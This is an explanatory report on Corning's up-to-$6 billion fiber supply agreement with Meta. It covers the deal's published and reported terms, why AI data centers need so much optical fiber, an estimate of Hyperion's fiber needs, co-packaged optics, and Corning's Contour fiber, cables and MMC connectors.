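# The Meta–Corning fiber supply agreement of January 2026

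## What Corning and Meta agreed

On January 27, 2026, the glass manufacturer Corning and the technology company Meta announced a multiyear supply agreement worth up to $6 billion. Corning will supply optical fiber, cable and related parts for Meta's data centers in the United States, and will expand its North Carolina factories to do so. Optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of very pure glass that carries data as pulses of light. The data centers Meta is building for artificial intelligence use a lot of it.

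The companies announced the deal in a short joint press release and did not attach the contract. Several details repeated in news coverage, including the end date, come from a CNBC interview with Corning's chief executive. A few others have no named source at either company.

### The two companies

Corning dates its origins to a glass business of 1851. It made the glass for Thomas Edison's light bulbs, then Pyrex cookware and television screens, and since 2007 it has supplied glass for the iPhone. In 1970 it invented the first low-loss optical fiber. Earlier fibers lost too much light to work over long distances. According to Corning's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2025, the company has about 67,200 employees and manufactures in 14 countries. Its optical communications business, which sells to telecom companies and data center operators, is its largest, with 38% of segment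 sales in 2025. A buyer like Meta has other possible suppliers, and Corning lists Amphenol, Fujikura, Sumitomo and Prysmian as its main competitors in this business.

Meta, formerly Facebook, runs social media and messaging apps, sells AI glasses, and is a hyperscaler, meaning a company that runs very large data centers. It plans 30 data centers, 26 of them in the US, according to CNBC's *Apple supplier Corning wins $6 billion from Meta for AI optical fiber* (2026), though Optics & Photonics News' *Corning and Meta Make Fiber Deal for Up to US$6 Billion* counts the 26 US sites as already completed or under construction. Two of the largest still under construction are Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Measured by the electrical power they can draw, Prometheus is a one-gigawatt site and Hyperion a five-gigawatt one. A gigawatt is roughly the output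 of a large nuclear reactor.

### Fiber, cable, connectors and fiber miles

Fiber-optic cable carries data between machines as light, while copper wire, the older method, carries it as electrical signals. *Fortune* reporter Goldman (2026) explains in *A Meta deal just turned this 175-year-old company into a linchpin* that fiber links tens of thousands of GPUs in an AI data center so that they can work as a single supercomputer. GPUs are the processors that do most of the computing in these buildings.

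A bare strand of glass is too delicate to install, so manufacturers bundle strands inside a protective jacket to make a cable. One cable may hold a handful of fibers or thousands. Connectors at the ends of the cable line up each strand with one in the next cable or with a port on equipment. The industry's term "connectivity products" covers these connectors, cables with factory-fitted connectors, and the housings that keep the joints in order. Each link also needs a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back, but the announcement does not include transceivers among the products.

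The industry measures fiber by the strand because cables hold different numbers of strands. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, so a one-mile cable with 1,000 strands holds 1,000 fiber miles. Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, told CNBC that Meta's Louisiana site alone will need 8 million miles of fiber. That would fill 8,000 miles of 1,000-strand cable.

### The published terms

The joint release, *Corning and Meta Announce Multi-year, up to $6 Billion Agreement* (Corning, 2026), gives only a few terms. The agreement is worth up to $6 billion and is "multiyear", with no stated start or end date. Corning will supply its latest optical fiber, cable and connectivity products, designed for the density and scale of advanced AI data centers, though the companies name no product lines. Corning will also expand production across its North Carolina operations, especially at its cable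 plant in Hickory, and expects the expansion to add jobs in the state.

Meta will be the "anchor customer" at Hickory, which usually means the buyer whose commitment justifies building or expanding a factory. CNBC reported that Corning is also enlarging the plant to meet demand from Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The release gives no figure for Meta's share of the plant's output.

The companies are also a little unclear about what Corning is building. In the body of the release, they call the Hickory project a "significant capacity expansion" of the existing plant, but in the list of key elements they call it a "new optical cable manufacturing facility". A new building beside the old one would fit both descriptions. Corning had already announced an expansion at Hickory in October 2025, according to Lightwave's *Corning inks $6B fiber data center deal with Meta* (2026), and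 the January release does not distinguish that project from the work it links to Meta.

Although both companies stress American manufacturing in the announcement, the published terms do not require Corning to make every part of Meta's order in the United States. The factories they mention make fiber and cable in North Carolina. Corning lists its hardware and equipment plants, which cover products such as connectors and cable assemblies, in Texas, Mexico, Germany, Poland and China.

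### Details that come from the press

The most widely repeated addition is the end date. CNBC, citing an interview with Weeks at the Hickory plant, reported that Meta has committed to paying Corning up to $6 billion "through 2030". This is good evidence because Weeks runs Corning and was speaking on the record, but it is weaker than a written term. The date applies to Meta's payments, and deliveries could follow a somewhat different schedule.

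Total Telecom's *Meta and Corning sign $6bn fibre deal to connect data centres* credits the agreement's end date to CNBC. Goldman presents the date as part of what Meta announced that day, although the joint release doesn't include one.

CNBC also reported that Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion sites will both use Corning cable under the new deal. It quoted nobody on this, though Weeks's estimate for the Louisiana site in the same interview makes the claim about Hyperion easy to believe. The release mentions only "the most advanced data centers" in the United States. How Meta will divide the fiber among its sites is unknown, and it may well have left itself free to decide later.

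Two other reported arrangements are plausible for a contract of this kind, but neither is a published term. Goldman writes that Corning will complete the plant expansion "with funding from Meta", but gives no source or amount. A commentator in IEEE ComSoc's *Fiber Optic Boost* calls the agreement "take-or-pay style", meaning that the buyer would pay for an agreed minimum even if it took less.

### What "up to $6 billion" promises

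"Up to" sets a ceiling. If Meta ends up paying Corning $3 billion, the announcement will still have been accurate. The wording alone does not reveal how far below the ceiling Meta may go, and at least three quite different contracts would fit it:

- Meta must buy $6 billion of products, provided that Corning can make them on time and to specification. "Up to" then covers the risk that Corning falls short.
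- Meta must buy some smaller amount and has the right to order more, to a total of $6 billion.
- The companies have settled prices and reserved factory capacity, and Meta owes money only as it places orders.

The last of these seems less likely, because the release's list of key elements uses the word "commitment", and CNBC also wrote that Meta "has committed to paying". An anchor customer with no obligation to buy would also be a poor reason to expand a factory. Yet "commitment of up to $6 billion" is an awkward phrase, since people normally commit to a minimum, but this figure is a maximum.

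Headlines tended to drop the words "up to", which made $6 billion look like the size of the order. Lightwave, Total Telecom and CNBC all did this, and Corning (2026) carried CNBC's headline over an extract from the interview on its own website.

### What the companies left out

The January announcement omits most of what an outsider would need to value the contract:

- **The minimum purchase.** Without it, nobody outside can tell which of the three contracts above Meta signed.
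- **Prices.** The companies give no price per fiber mile or per cable, and no rule for changing prices if Corning's costs or the market move.
- **Volumes.** There is no number of fiber miles, cables or connectors, so a reader cannot work back to a price either.
- **The yearly schedule.** Equal payments over the five years from 2026 to 2030 would come to $1.2 billion a year at the ceiling. With new capacity still to build, a slow start and larger later years seem more likely.
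- **Any prepayment.** If Meta is helping to pay for the expansion, the amount and the form are unknown.
- **Exit terms.** The companies do not state whether Meta can cancel, delay or resell what it has ordered, or what it would owe if it did.

Some of this secrecy is ordinary, since a supplier negotiating with several hyperscalers at once has little reason to show each of them what the others pay. But Corning disclosed more about a later contract. In September 2026 it agreed to supply the telecom company Verizon with more than 80 million miles of fiber from 2027 through 2032 (Neenan, 2026, *Verizon, Corning Ink Multibillion-Dollar Fiber Deal*). The Meta announcement gave a maximum dollar value but no volume and no start or end date.

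Corning's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March, filed on May 1, does not name Meta or mention the agreement, and its exhibits do not include a supply contract. Total customer deposits, which buyers pay in advance to secure future supply, fell from about $1.5 billion to about $1.3 billion over the quarter. The drop roughly matches the amount that Corning moved from deposits into revenue, so Corning almost certainly did not receive a large new deposit from Meta or anyone else during those months. Meta could have paid earlier or later, or in some other form.

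Corning's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for April to June records a $1.0 billion deposit under a long-term supply agreement, but there is no good basis for counting it as Meta's. The filing's note on revenue does not name the customer. That customer received a warrant, which is a right to buy Corning shares at a set price, and the terms that Corning and Meta published include no warrant. The agreement in the filing also runs through December 31, 2029, a year before the end date that Weeks gave CNBC for the Meta agreement.

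### The reasons each side gave

Weeks presented the agreement mainly in terms of American industry. In the release, which the trade site Optics.org carried in its US wording as *Corning and Meta agree 'up to $6 billion' fiber deal* (2026), Weeks said the agreement reflected Corning's commitment to develop and manufacture the technologies behind data centers in the United States, and that with Meta "we're strengthening domestic supply chains". In the CNBC interview, Weeks focused more on sales, saying that customers phone constantly to ask how they can get more fiber and predicting that hyperscalers would become Corning's biggest customers the following year.

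Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in the release that the most advanced data centers require "world-class partners and American manufacturing", and that the partnership would create skilled jobs and "help secure the U.S. lead in the global AI race". Discussing Meta's American sites with CNBC, Kaplan said, "We want to have a domestic supply chain that's available to support that." Asked about China, Kaplan called losing the AI race "a real risk" if the United States made the wrong policy choices and investments.

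Kaplan handles Meta's relations with governments and does not run its data centers or purchasing. His arguments about jobs, domestic factories and competition with China are persuasive in Washington. He may be sincere, and a supplier close to the building sites also has practical advantages. But he was making the public case for the deal, and the people who negotiated it could have had other priorities.

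Meta's announcement, reposted as *Meta announces up to 6 billion agreement with Corning*, adds that the servers and other hardware in its data centers must exchange information in near real time. Meta relies on fiber for this, both for its apps and glasses and for its goal of "personalized superintelligence". This technical reason explains why Meta needs fiber, but not why it signed up for several years of it at once instead of continuing to order as each building went up.

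## Why AI data centers need so much optical fiber

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than one GPU can do, so engineers split the work among thousands of them. Each GPU works briefly on its share, then exchanges results with others before the next step can begin. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Meta wrote to manage this exchange on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. A finished model can also run across many GPUs, with smaller messages but less tolerance for delay. In both cases, expensive GPUs sit idle when data arrives late.

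### A second network beside the ordinary one

Every data center has a network that handles users' requests, loads data from storage and lets engineers manage the machines. This network handles traffic between GPUs poorly, and Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) explains why. An ordinary network uses a formula to assign each stream of data to one of several parallel links. This works well with many small streams, but training produces a few enormous ones. Two of them can be assigned to the same link and congest it while the other links are nearly empty.

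Storage traffic would make this worse if it shared the GPU network, since engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model in case something fails. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) therefore has two physically separate networks. One carries only traffic between GPUs, and the other carries storage and management traffic. Meta makes the same division and calls the GPU network the "backend". Weeks was referring to this separation when he described AI fiber to CNBC as a "whole separate network".

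AI data centers use far more optical equipment than traditional cloud data centers. Nvidia (2025) put the power draw of the transceivers for 100,000 servers at 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud data center and 40 megawatts in an AI one. Some of this roughly 17-fold difference comes from faster transceivers rather than more links. Nvidia sells switches designed to cut this power use, so it had a reason to choose a striking comparison.

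### From one GPU to another

A switch is a device that receives data on one port and forwards it through another, toward its destination. Meta's large switches have 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). No single switch can join 100,000 GPUs, so engineers stack switches in layers. In the network that Si and colleagues describe, a block of data travels between GPUs in two different buildings like this:

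1. The sending GPU passes the data to a network card in its server as an electrical signal.
2. If the link to the first switch is optical, a transceiver on the card turns the signal into pulses of laser light and sends them down a fiber.
3. At the rack switch, another transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal. The switch reads the destination and picks an outgoing port, where a third transceiver produces light again.
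4. The data passes through a cluster switch, which joins the racks in one part of the building, and then an aggregator switch, which joins the parts.
5. A longer fiber leads to an aggregator switch in the second building. From there the data comes down through a cluster switch and a rack switch to the receiving GPU.

The trip crosses six switches and seven links, which need fourteen transceivers if every link is optical. Si and colleagues found that, compared with the delay between GPUs in the same rack, the delay was 7 times as long between racks in one part of a building, 15 times as long between parts, and 30 times as long between buildings. Both the switches and the longer cables add delay.

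The layers of switches also account for much of the fiber. For every GPU to send data to any other at full speed, each added layer needs roughly one more link per GPU. Engineers save fiber through oversubscription, which means giving the upper layers less capacity than the GPUs could fill. At a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the upward links can carry a bit over a fifth of the traffic that could arrive from below.

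### Copper inside the rack, fiber outside it

The fastest links are the shortest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which 72 GPUs in a rack share connections that give each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second in total, or 7,200 gigabits per second each way. Between racks, each GPU gets 400 gigabits per second, one-eighteenth as much. Engineers call the network within a rack "scale-up", because it makes a group of GPUs behave like one bigger machine, and the network between racks "scale-out".

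Scale-up links inside a rack have almost always been copper, while the scale-out network runs mainly on fiber. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* gives the limit for copper, and Meta's engineering posts give the distances for its fiber:

| Link | Reach | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one rack | Under 2 meters | Mostly copper |
| Most links between racks and switches in a data center | Up to 500 meters | Fiber |
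| Between neighboring buildings | Up to 3 kilometers | Fiber |
| Between nearby sites | Up to 10 kilometers | Fiber with longer-reach transceivers |
| Between more distant sites | Over 10 kilometers | Fiber carrying many colors of light at once |

Copper can carry fast signals only a short distance because they lose energy along the wire. To carry more data each second, an electrical signal has to alternate faster, and Laser Focus World's *‘Optics when you must’ arrives for data centers* (2026) describes two losses that grow with frequency. The first is the skin effect. A rapidly changing current creates magnetic fields that push it out of the middle of the wire and into a thin layer at the surface. At about 53 gigahertz, a typical frequency in today's AI data centers, this layer is only 0.3 micrometers thick. Most of the copper then carries almost no current, and the resistance can be more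 than 100 times what it would be for a steady current. The second loss occurs in the insulation around the wire, whose molecules lag behind the changing field and turn part of the signal into heat.

In Matthew Crowley's article, a good 2-meter copper cable loses over 90% of a signal's power at 50 gigahertz. At that rate, less than 1% would be left after 4 meters and less than 0.1% after 6. Light in a fiber loses far less power and can travel for kilometers. Crowley, who runs a company that makes optical parts, predicts that all-copper AI data centers will soon be inconceivable, but copper's signal losses are the same whether or not he is right.

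Copper is usually the better choice over the short distances it can cover. Microsoft found that optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper ones, mainly because lasers and their electronics are more delicate than a wire. Manufacturers pack so many GPUs into each rack partly so that copper can connect them, even though such racks can draw hundreds of kilowatts and are hard to cool.

### Meta's own designs

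Meta's largest training clusters grew from about 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 in less than two years, according to Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025). At that size a cluster no longer fits in one building, which *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) treats as inevitable above 100,000 GPUs. Electrical power is part of the reason. A Meta engineer told Converge Digest that even within a data center, power limits force the company to spread GPUs over large distances, which lengthens the cables.

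Si and colleagues also report that Meta increased the number of links. The network it built for its earlier Llama 3 model had an oversubscription ratio of 7 to 1 between parts of a building. The newer network has a ratio of 2.8 to 1, so its upper layer has two and a half times as much capacity for the same number of GPUs.

Meta has since published two designs for a whole building. One, Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), splits data into small cells, spreads them over all the available links and reassembles them in order at the far end, which avoids the congestion described above. It connects 18,432 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second each, with no oversubscription. Meta connects five such groups through a further layer of switches with 4.5-to-1 oversubscription, for a total of about 92,000 GPUs. Meta accepts the lower capacity there because it divides up training jobs so that little traffic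 crosses that layer.

The second design, Non-Scheduled Fabric, uses three layers of simpler switches that hold less data in memory and add less delay. Meta describes it as a foundation for its largest clusters, including Prometheus.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains how the company joins these building-sized networks. Prometheus will occupy several data center buildings in one region. A layer of large switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, will connect the buildings' networks. The switches have enough memory to buffer traffic sent over long cables. The layer works with both network designs, and the capacity within a network is typically around 4.5 times the capacity of its links to the layer. Between a pair of regions, the layer can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second. A petabit is a million gigabits, so this equals 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 gigabits per second each.

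The number of strands this takes depends on distance. For sites more than 10 kilometers apart, Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes equipment that sends 64 such links over a single pair of fibers, each in a different color of light. The 20,000 to 60,000 links would need only about 310 to 940 pairs. Over shorter distances, Meta uses cheaper transceivers that don't combine links this way, so the same capacity takes 64 times as many fibers. A long route between sites can therefore contain fewer strands than a short one across a campus.

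Even so, Meta usually has to bury new fiber for these routes. It wrote in October 2025 that the connection between one pair of AI sites was twice the size of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

### Estimating the fiber in Louisiana

Weeks's figure of 8 million miles of fiber for Hyperion, the Louisiana site, is about 0.6% of the 1.3 billion miles that Corning says it has made in total. He did not explain how he calculated it, and Meta's posts do not describe Hyperion's network. But a rough estimate is possible from the number of GPUs, the layers of links, the fibers in each link and the average length of a strand.

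Hyperion's five gigawatts could power 2.5 million GPUs if each one, with its share of the servers, switches and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts. Two kilowatts is an assumption, and future GPUs may well draw more. Meta's wording is of little help in checking the estimate, since it describes the one-gigawatt Prometheus as having "tens of thousands" of GPUs, while the same assumption would give 500,000.

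**Layers: three.** This follows Meta's three-layer designs and assumes one full-speed link of 800 gigabits per second for each GPU at each layer.

Meta uses two main types of transceiver inside its data centers. Under the Ethernet standards, a 400-gigabit DR4 transceiver sends four streams of data on four separate fibers and receives on four more, so it needs eight. An FR4 transceiver sends all four streams on one fiber, as different colors of light, and receives on another, so it needs two. Meta is introducing DR4 between GPU servers and switches, and uses FR4 between switches. An 800-gigabit link takes two of either type, so it has 16 fibers at the first layer, between servers and switches, and 4 at each of the next two layers, between switches. The average across the three layers is eight fibers per link.

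Meta publishes no average link length, so this estimate assumes 100 meters. Meta's transceivers with a 500-meter range are meant for most links inside a data center, but many of those links are much shorter.

Multiplying these gives 60 million strands with a total length of 6 billion meters, or about 3.7 million miles. Weeks's figure is a little over twice as high. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone:

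| Assumption | Range tried | Result, million fiber miles |
|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU | 3 to 1.5 kilowatts | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Layers of links | 2 to 4 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Fibers per link | 4 to 16 | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| Average length | 50 to 500 meters | 1.9 to 18.6 |

The estimate depends most on the average length, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. An average of 215 meters, which is plausible for a site with several very large buildings, would give exactly 8 million miles. Weeks's figure works out to 3.2 miles of fiber per GPU.

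The estimate also leaves out the ordinary network, spare strands and cables to other sites, which would raise the total, and oversubscription in the upper layers, which would lower it. It is also unclear whether Weeks meant the full five gigawatts, which Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes as coming online over several years. So 8 million miles is believable, but any figure from 2 million to 15 million would have been as well.

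In July 2026, Corning counted about 16 fibers per GPU for scale-out, according to Converge Digest. That matches the first layer in the estimate but is lower than the 24 for all three layers. If the total were 16 fibers per GPU, the average strand would have to be about 320 meters long to reach Weeks's figure.

Better network design could reduce these numbers. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's Ethernet equipment, recommends switches with more ports and networks with fewer layers, partly because they simplify the cabling. In the estimate, a network with two layers instead of three needs a third less fiber.

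### Does light use less power?

Weeks also told CNBC that "moving photons is between five and 20 times lower power usage than moving electrons", and concluded that fiber will inevitably move closer to the processors. On Corning's January 28 earnings call, he put the advantage at more than three times even over very short lengths, rising to 20 times or more for longer links and higher data rates, according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript.

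Microsoft's researchers describe the copper links used in data centers today as power-efficient and write that today's optical links "consume far more power". Microsoft benefits from pointing out the faults of existing optical links because it is developing a rival kind, but it also runs data centers that use large numbers of both copper and optical links.

Light loses very little energy as it travels through a fiber, but producing it takes a laser, and most transceivers also contain a chip that cleans up the electrical signal. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives a typical figure of 21 picojoules per bit for ordinary plug-in transceivers. At 800 gigabits per second, that is about 17 watts per transceiver, and every link needs two. A simple copper cable has neither a laser nor a chip. Over a meter or so, fiber saves less energy along the way than the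 conversion at each end uses.

A plain copper cable cannot carry the signal over 50 meters at these speeds, so there is little to compare at that distance. Weeks's claim therefore makes most sense as a prediction about future optical parts that waste less energy in conversion. At distances where copper still works, the claim is wrong for the optical links now on sale.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

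Co-packaged optics is the main attempt to reduce that waste. In an ordinary switch, the transceivers plug into the front panel, and electrical signals from the switch chip have to cross a circuit board to reach them. Nvidia puts the loss on this path at 22 decibels, which leaves less than 1% of the signal's power. In a co-packaged switch, the parts that convert between electricity and light sit in the same package as the chip, and the fiber plugs straight into the switch. The loss falls to 4 decibels, leaving about 40% of the power. The switch can then do without the clean-up chips, and Nvidia says each port draws 5 watts instead of 25.

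This five-to-one saving compares two kinds of optics, so it does not confirm Weeks's comparison with copper. The saving also depends on the design. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* found that some co-packaged designs were not much more efficient than plug-in transceivers without the clean-up chip, once it counted the electronics in the main chip.

By late 2026, co-packaged switches were in production but still scarce. The cloud company Lambda put Nvidia's first model into service in June, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reported that Nvidia later moved its Ethernet version into full production, and names Meta among the first adopters. Meta has also finished testing a co-packaged switch from Broadcom, according to Xu's *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*.

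Switches with co-packaged optics (CPO) are difficult to make in sufficient numbers. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cites the research firm TrendForce on possible bottlenecks, including the share of optical parts that come out working and the limited capacity for advanced chip packaging. Some companies are hedging with near-packaged optics (NPO), which put the optical parts close to the chip but outside its package. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis sees this as an interim step. TrendForce still expects CPO and NPO together to grow from about $100 million in 2025 to more than $39 billion in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028*.

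Replacing the transceivers in switches does not add many fibers, because those links are already optical. Replacing copper with fiber inside the racks would be a larger change for Corning. Weeks told CNBC that this is "inevitable" once a rack holds hundreds of GPUs. But when an analyst asked on the January call whether Corning's sales plan through 2028 depended on this, Weeks answered that "we do not have a significant revenue amount for scale-up included". He was unsure whether the change would begin before 2028 or come mostly after.

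By May 2026 Corning was more confident. It told investors that it expected growth as "optical scale up takes hold", and set a target of $10 billion in yearly sales by 2030 for a new photonics business, which covers the optical parts themselves. In July it published the fiber count behind this optimism. A GPU with entirely optical scale-up links would need 144 fibers on top of the 16 for scale-out, or 160 in all. Weeks stressed that real systems would fall between 16 and 160. Yang's Chinese-language report on the July call, *康宁电话会*, adds that Corning expected fiber per GPU to grow 1.3 to 1.5 times by 2028, and that its finance chief called the timing one of the biggest uncertainties in the forecast.

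Ten times as many fibers would require far less than ten times the fiber miles, because the new strands would be short. If each GPU needed 144 new strands, each 5 meters long, the 2.5 million GPUs in the Louisiana estimate would need about 1.1 million more miles of fiber, an increase of 30%. The number of fiber ends to connect would grow far more than the total length of fiber, so a fully optical rack would increase Corning's connector sales more than its fiber sales.

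## The fiber, cable and connectors Corning supplies

Weeks showed CNBC a cable called Contour during a tour of the Hickory plant. According to CNBC's article, which Ubirata Online reposted, Contour fits twice as many strands into a standard conduit, the pipe that protects cable, and replaces 16 connectors with one. The joint release names no products, so Contour is only the most likely candidate for what Meta is buying. Fibre Systems also links the deal to Corning's RocketRibbon cable with Contour fiber.

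### How a fiber guides light

An optical fiber has three layers. The glass core in the middle is about 9 micrometers wide (a micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter). The cladding, a second kind of glass, surrounds the core and brings the diameter to 125 micrometers. A plastic outer coating protects the glass.

Light travels slightly more slowly in the core than in the cladding, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects entirely back into the core. This effect, called total internal reflection, also makes the surface of a swimming pool look like a mirror from below. The core is so narrow that light of the wavelengths in use can travel along it in only one way, which keeps the pulses from spreading out and blurring together.

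Based on the refractive index on Corning's data sheet, light travels through Contour Pro, one of two versions of the fiber, at about 68% of its speed in a vacuum, taking about half a microsecond to cover 100 meters. CNBC described fiber as faster, writing that it carries data at nearly the speed of light.

### Why a thinner fiber is hard to make

Ordinary signal loss is a small problem inside a data center. Corning specifies a maximum loss of 0.34 decibels per kilometer for Contour Pro at one common wavelength. At that rate, about 96% of the light remains after 500 meters, the reach of most of Meta's links within a data center.

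Bends matter more, because light leaks out of a bent fiber, and more escapes as the bend gets tighter. At a longer wavelength, Contour Pro may lose up to 2% of its light in one turn around a rod with a 10-millimeter radius, and up to 11% if the radius is 7.5 millimeters.

Packing fibers together causes a less visible loss called microbending. In a white paper on Contour fiber, Corning (2022) explains that fibers in a crowded cable press against each other and against the tube around them. The pressure puts tiny kinks in the glass, and each kink lets out a little light. The coating cushions the glass, and in Corning's tests, fibers with larger coating diameters were less sensitive to microbending.

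The main difficulty with Contour is that a thinner coating has to cushion the glass better. The whole strand is 190 micrometers across, down from 242 in older fiber, but the glass is still 125 micrometers wide so that it fits existing connectors and can be joined to older fiber. The coating therefore shrinks from about 58 micrometers thick to about 32.

One approach is to make the inner part of the coating very soft. *Small diameter low attenuation optical fiber*, a Corning patent (Bennett, Bickham and colleagues, 2021), describes an inner coating softer than ordinary rubber with a second coating around it. The glass in that fiber is less than 90 micrometers wide, so the patent shows how Corning has tackled the problem but does not describe Contour. CNBC reported that Weeks's name is on the Contour patent but did not identify the patent, and Weeks is not among the inventors on this one.

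CNBC also wrote that Corning invented Contour specifically for AI, which is doubtful for the fiber. Corning's 2022 white paper came out before ChatGPT and discusses telecom networks, remote work and video streaming. When the fiber launched, The Fast Mode described it as a product for 5G, cloud computing and home broadband. The claim is more believable for the cables and connectors that Corning later built around the fiber.

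### Twice as many strands in the same space

Corning's product page *Contour™ Flow Cable* gives a more exact version of the conduit claim, that the cable fits 1,728 fibers in the same width as an older cable with 864. Thinner fiber and tighter packing both contribute to the higher density.

A fiber's cross-sectional area is proportional to the square of its diameter, so going from 242 to 190 micrometers reduces the area by 38%, which Corning rounds to 40%. This makes room for 1.62 times as many fibers in the same space, which would raise the count from 864 to about 1,400. To reach 1,728, Corning must also pack the fibers 1.23 times as tightly. On a logarithmic scale, the fairest way to compare effects that multiply, thinner fiber accounts for 70% of the doubling and tighter packing for 30%.

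The table below uses Corning's published cable sizes as a check. The sizes for the oldest cable come from Corning's *RocketRibbon™ Extreme Density Cable* (2018), those for the 200-micrometer cable from the 2022 white paper, and those for the two Contour cables from Corning's *RocketRibbon® XD Cable-200 Flow* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from those sizes.

| Fiber diameter | Fibers | Cable diameter | Fibers per square millimeter | Share of cable's cross-section filled by fiber |
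|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 micrometers | 1,728 | 25 mm | 3.5 | 16% |
| 200 micrometers | 3,456 | 29 mm | 5.2 | 16% |
| 190 micrometers (Contour) | 1,728 | 20.1 mm | 5.4 | 15% |
| 190 micrometers (Contour) | 3,456 | 26 mm | 6.5 | 18% |

The larger Contour cable holds twice as many fibers as the 2018 cable and is only a millimeter wider. Its fiber density is 1.85 times as high, mostly because the fiber is thinner (a factor of 1.62) and partly because it is packed more tightly (a factor of 1.14). The tighter packing is probably due in part to the ribbons, which are rows of 12 fibers joined side by side. Older ribbons are stiff and stack into rectangular blocks that leave gaps in a round cable, while Corning's newer "Flow Ribbons" are flexible enough to fill some of those gaps.

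The smaller Contour cable improves less on the 2018 cable. It is 1.55 times as dense, which is less than thinner fiber alone should give, because the jacket and strengthening rods take up a larger share of a narrow cable.

"Twice as many" also depends on which older cable Corning uses for comparison. Corning (2015) was already offering a 200-micrometer fiber, and the larger Contour cable is only 24% denser than the 200-micrometer cable in the table. Fibre Systems' *200 micron fiber enables new cable designs* made a similar claim for the earlier fiber, reporting that 24 of the thinner fibers fit in roughly the space of 12 conventional ones.

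On the January 28 earnings call, Weeks told analysts that the new products give customers better optical performance "in about half the space", according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript. He did not define the space but most likely meant the cross-sectional area that a given number of strands takes up in a duct. By that measure, the larger Contour cable needs 54% as much space as the 2018 design. A cable with half the cross-sectional area is still 71% as wide.

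In *New Fiber, Cable, and Connectors to Build Tomorrow's AI Networks*, Echahamian (2026), a Corning vice president, describes a Contour cable that is about half the diameter of older ribbon cables and fits twice as much fiber in the same space. These figures seem to conflict, because half the diameter would mean a quarter of the cross-section. The difference may come from how crews install the cable. They blow it through a small tube with compressed air, and it needs room to move. In Corning's 2022 example, a tube with an outer diameter of 14 millimeters takes a cable of at most about 8 millimeters, so the cable fills at most about a third of the space the tube occupies.

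Denser cable helps most when a company's ducts are already full. Corning's Nilson Gabela told the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance that customers can reuse existing ducts, with "no new digging, no permits required" (*Contour Flow High-Density Cable is the Centerpiece of Corning’s GlassWorks AI*). Meta gains less from this on a new campus such as Hyperion, where it can choose the size and number of ducts. There, smaller cables mainly save room in crowded trays and racks and are easier to handle. A kilometer of the 1,728-fiber Contour cable weighs 240 kilograms, compared with 452 for the 2018 version.

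### One connector in place of 16

CNBC did not explain which 16 connectors Contour replaces, but they most likely hold one fiber each. The common LC connector holds one fiber, though installers often clip two together. Corning's AI products use a newer type, the MMC, and *MMC Connectors for Hyperscale AI Data Centers* describes versions with 16 to 32 fibers. One 16-fiber MMC could hold all the fibers of an 800-gigabit link between a GPU server and its first switch.

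A data center that already uses MPOs, an older type of connector that also holds many fibers, would get far less than a 16-fold reduction. Corning claims up to three times as many fibers in the same space as with MPOs. Molex's *MMC Cable Assemblies and Adapters* gives the example of merging two 8-fiber MPOs into one 16-fiber MMC.

The MMC connector is smaller because the design around the fibers is more compact. Thinner fiber contributes little. Inside the connector, a small block called a ferrule holds the fiber ends in a row and lines them up with the ends in the opposite connector. The ferrule spaces them 250 micrometers apart, which is enough room for the older, wider fiber.

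When a connector holds more fibers, dirt can also disrupt more of them. Brown (2026), in *Connectivity Designed for Today's AI Data Center Environments*, explains that a dust particle is typically 2 to 5 micrometers wide. At the upper end, it could cover almost a third of a 9-micrometer core. Corning's newest MMC has lenses that widen each beam to between 60 and 80 micrometers and send it across a small air gap. The same particle would then block less than 1% of the beam. Brown works for Corning and gives no failure rates from working data centers, but the geometry supports the claim that dust affects a wider beam less.

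### Why factory-fitted cable saves time

Technicians join two cables without connectors by fusion splicing: they strip the fibers, cut the ends cleanly and melt them together. They can splice a ribbon of 12 fibers at once, but a 3,456-fiber cable needs 288 of these splices at each end. With pre-assembled cable, Corning fits and tests the connectors at the factory, which it can do while the building is under construction. Workers on site then pull the cable into place, check and clean the ends, and plug them in.

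Pulling the cable is a little awkward because the finished ends are delicate and wider than bare fiber. Verdict reports that Corning has patented an assembly with a grip that takes the strain of pulling and then comes off easily. Meta would also have to order the right lengths in advance, and a connector usually loses more light than a splice. Corning's tests found a typical loss of 0.02 decibels for a splice of Contour fiber, while Molex allows up to 0.35 decibels for its MMC assemblies. The Molex figure is a maximum, but it equals the loss in about a kilometer of fiber. Accepting that loss for faster installation is reasonable on short links and less attractive on a long route with many joints.

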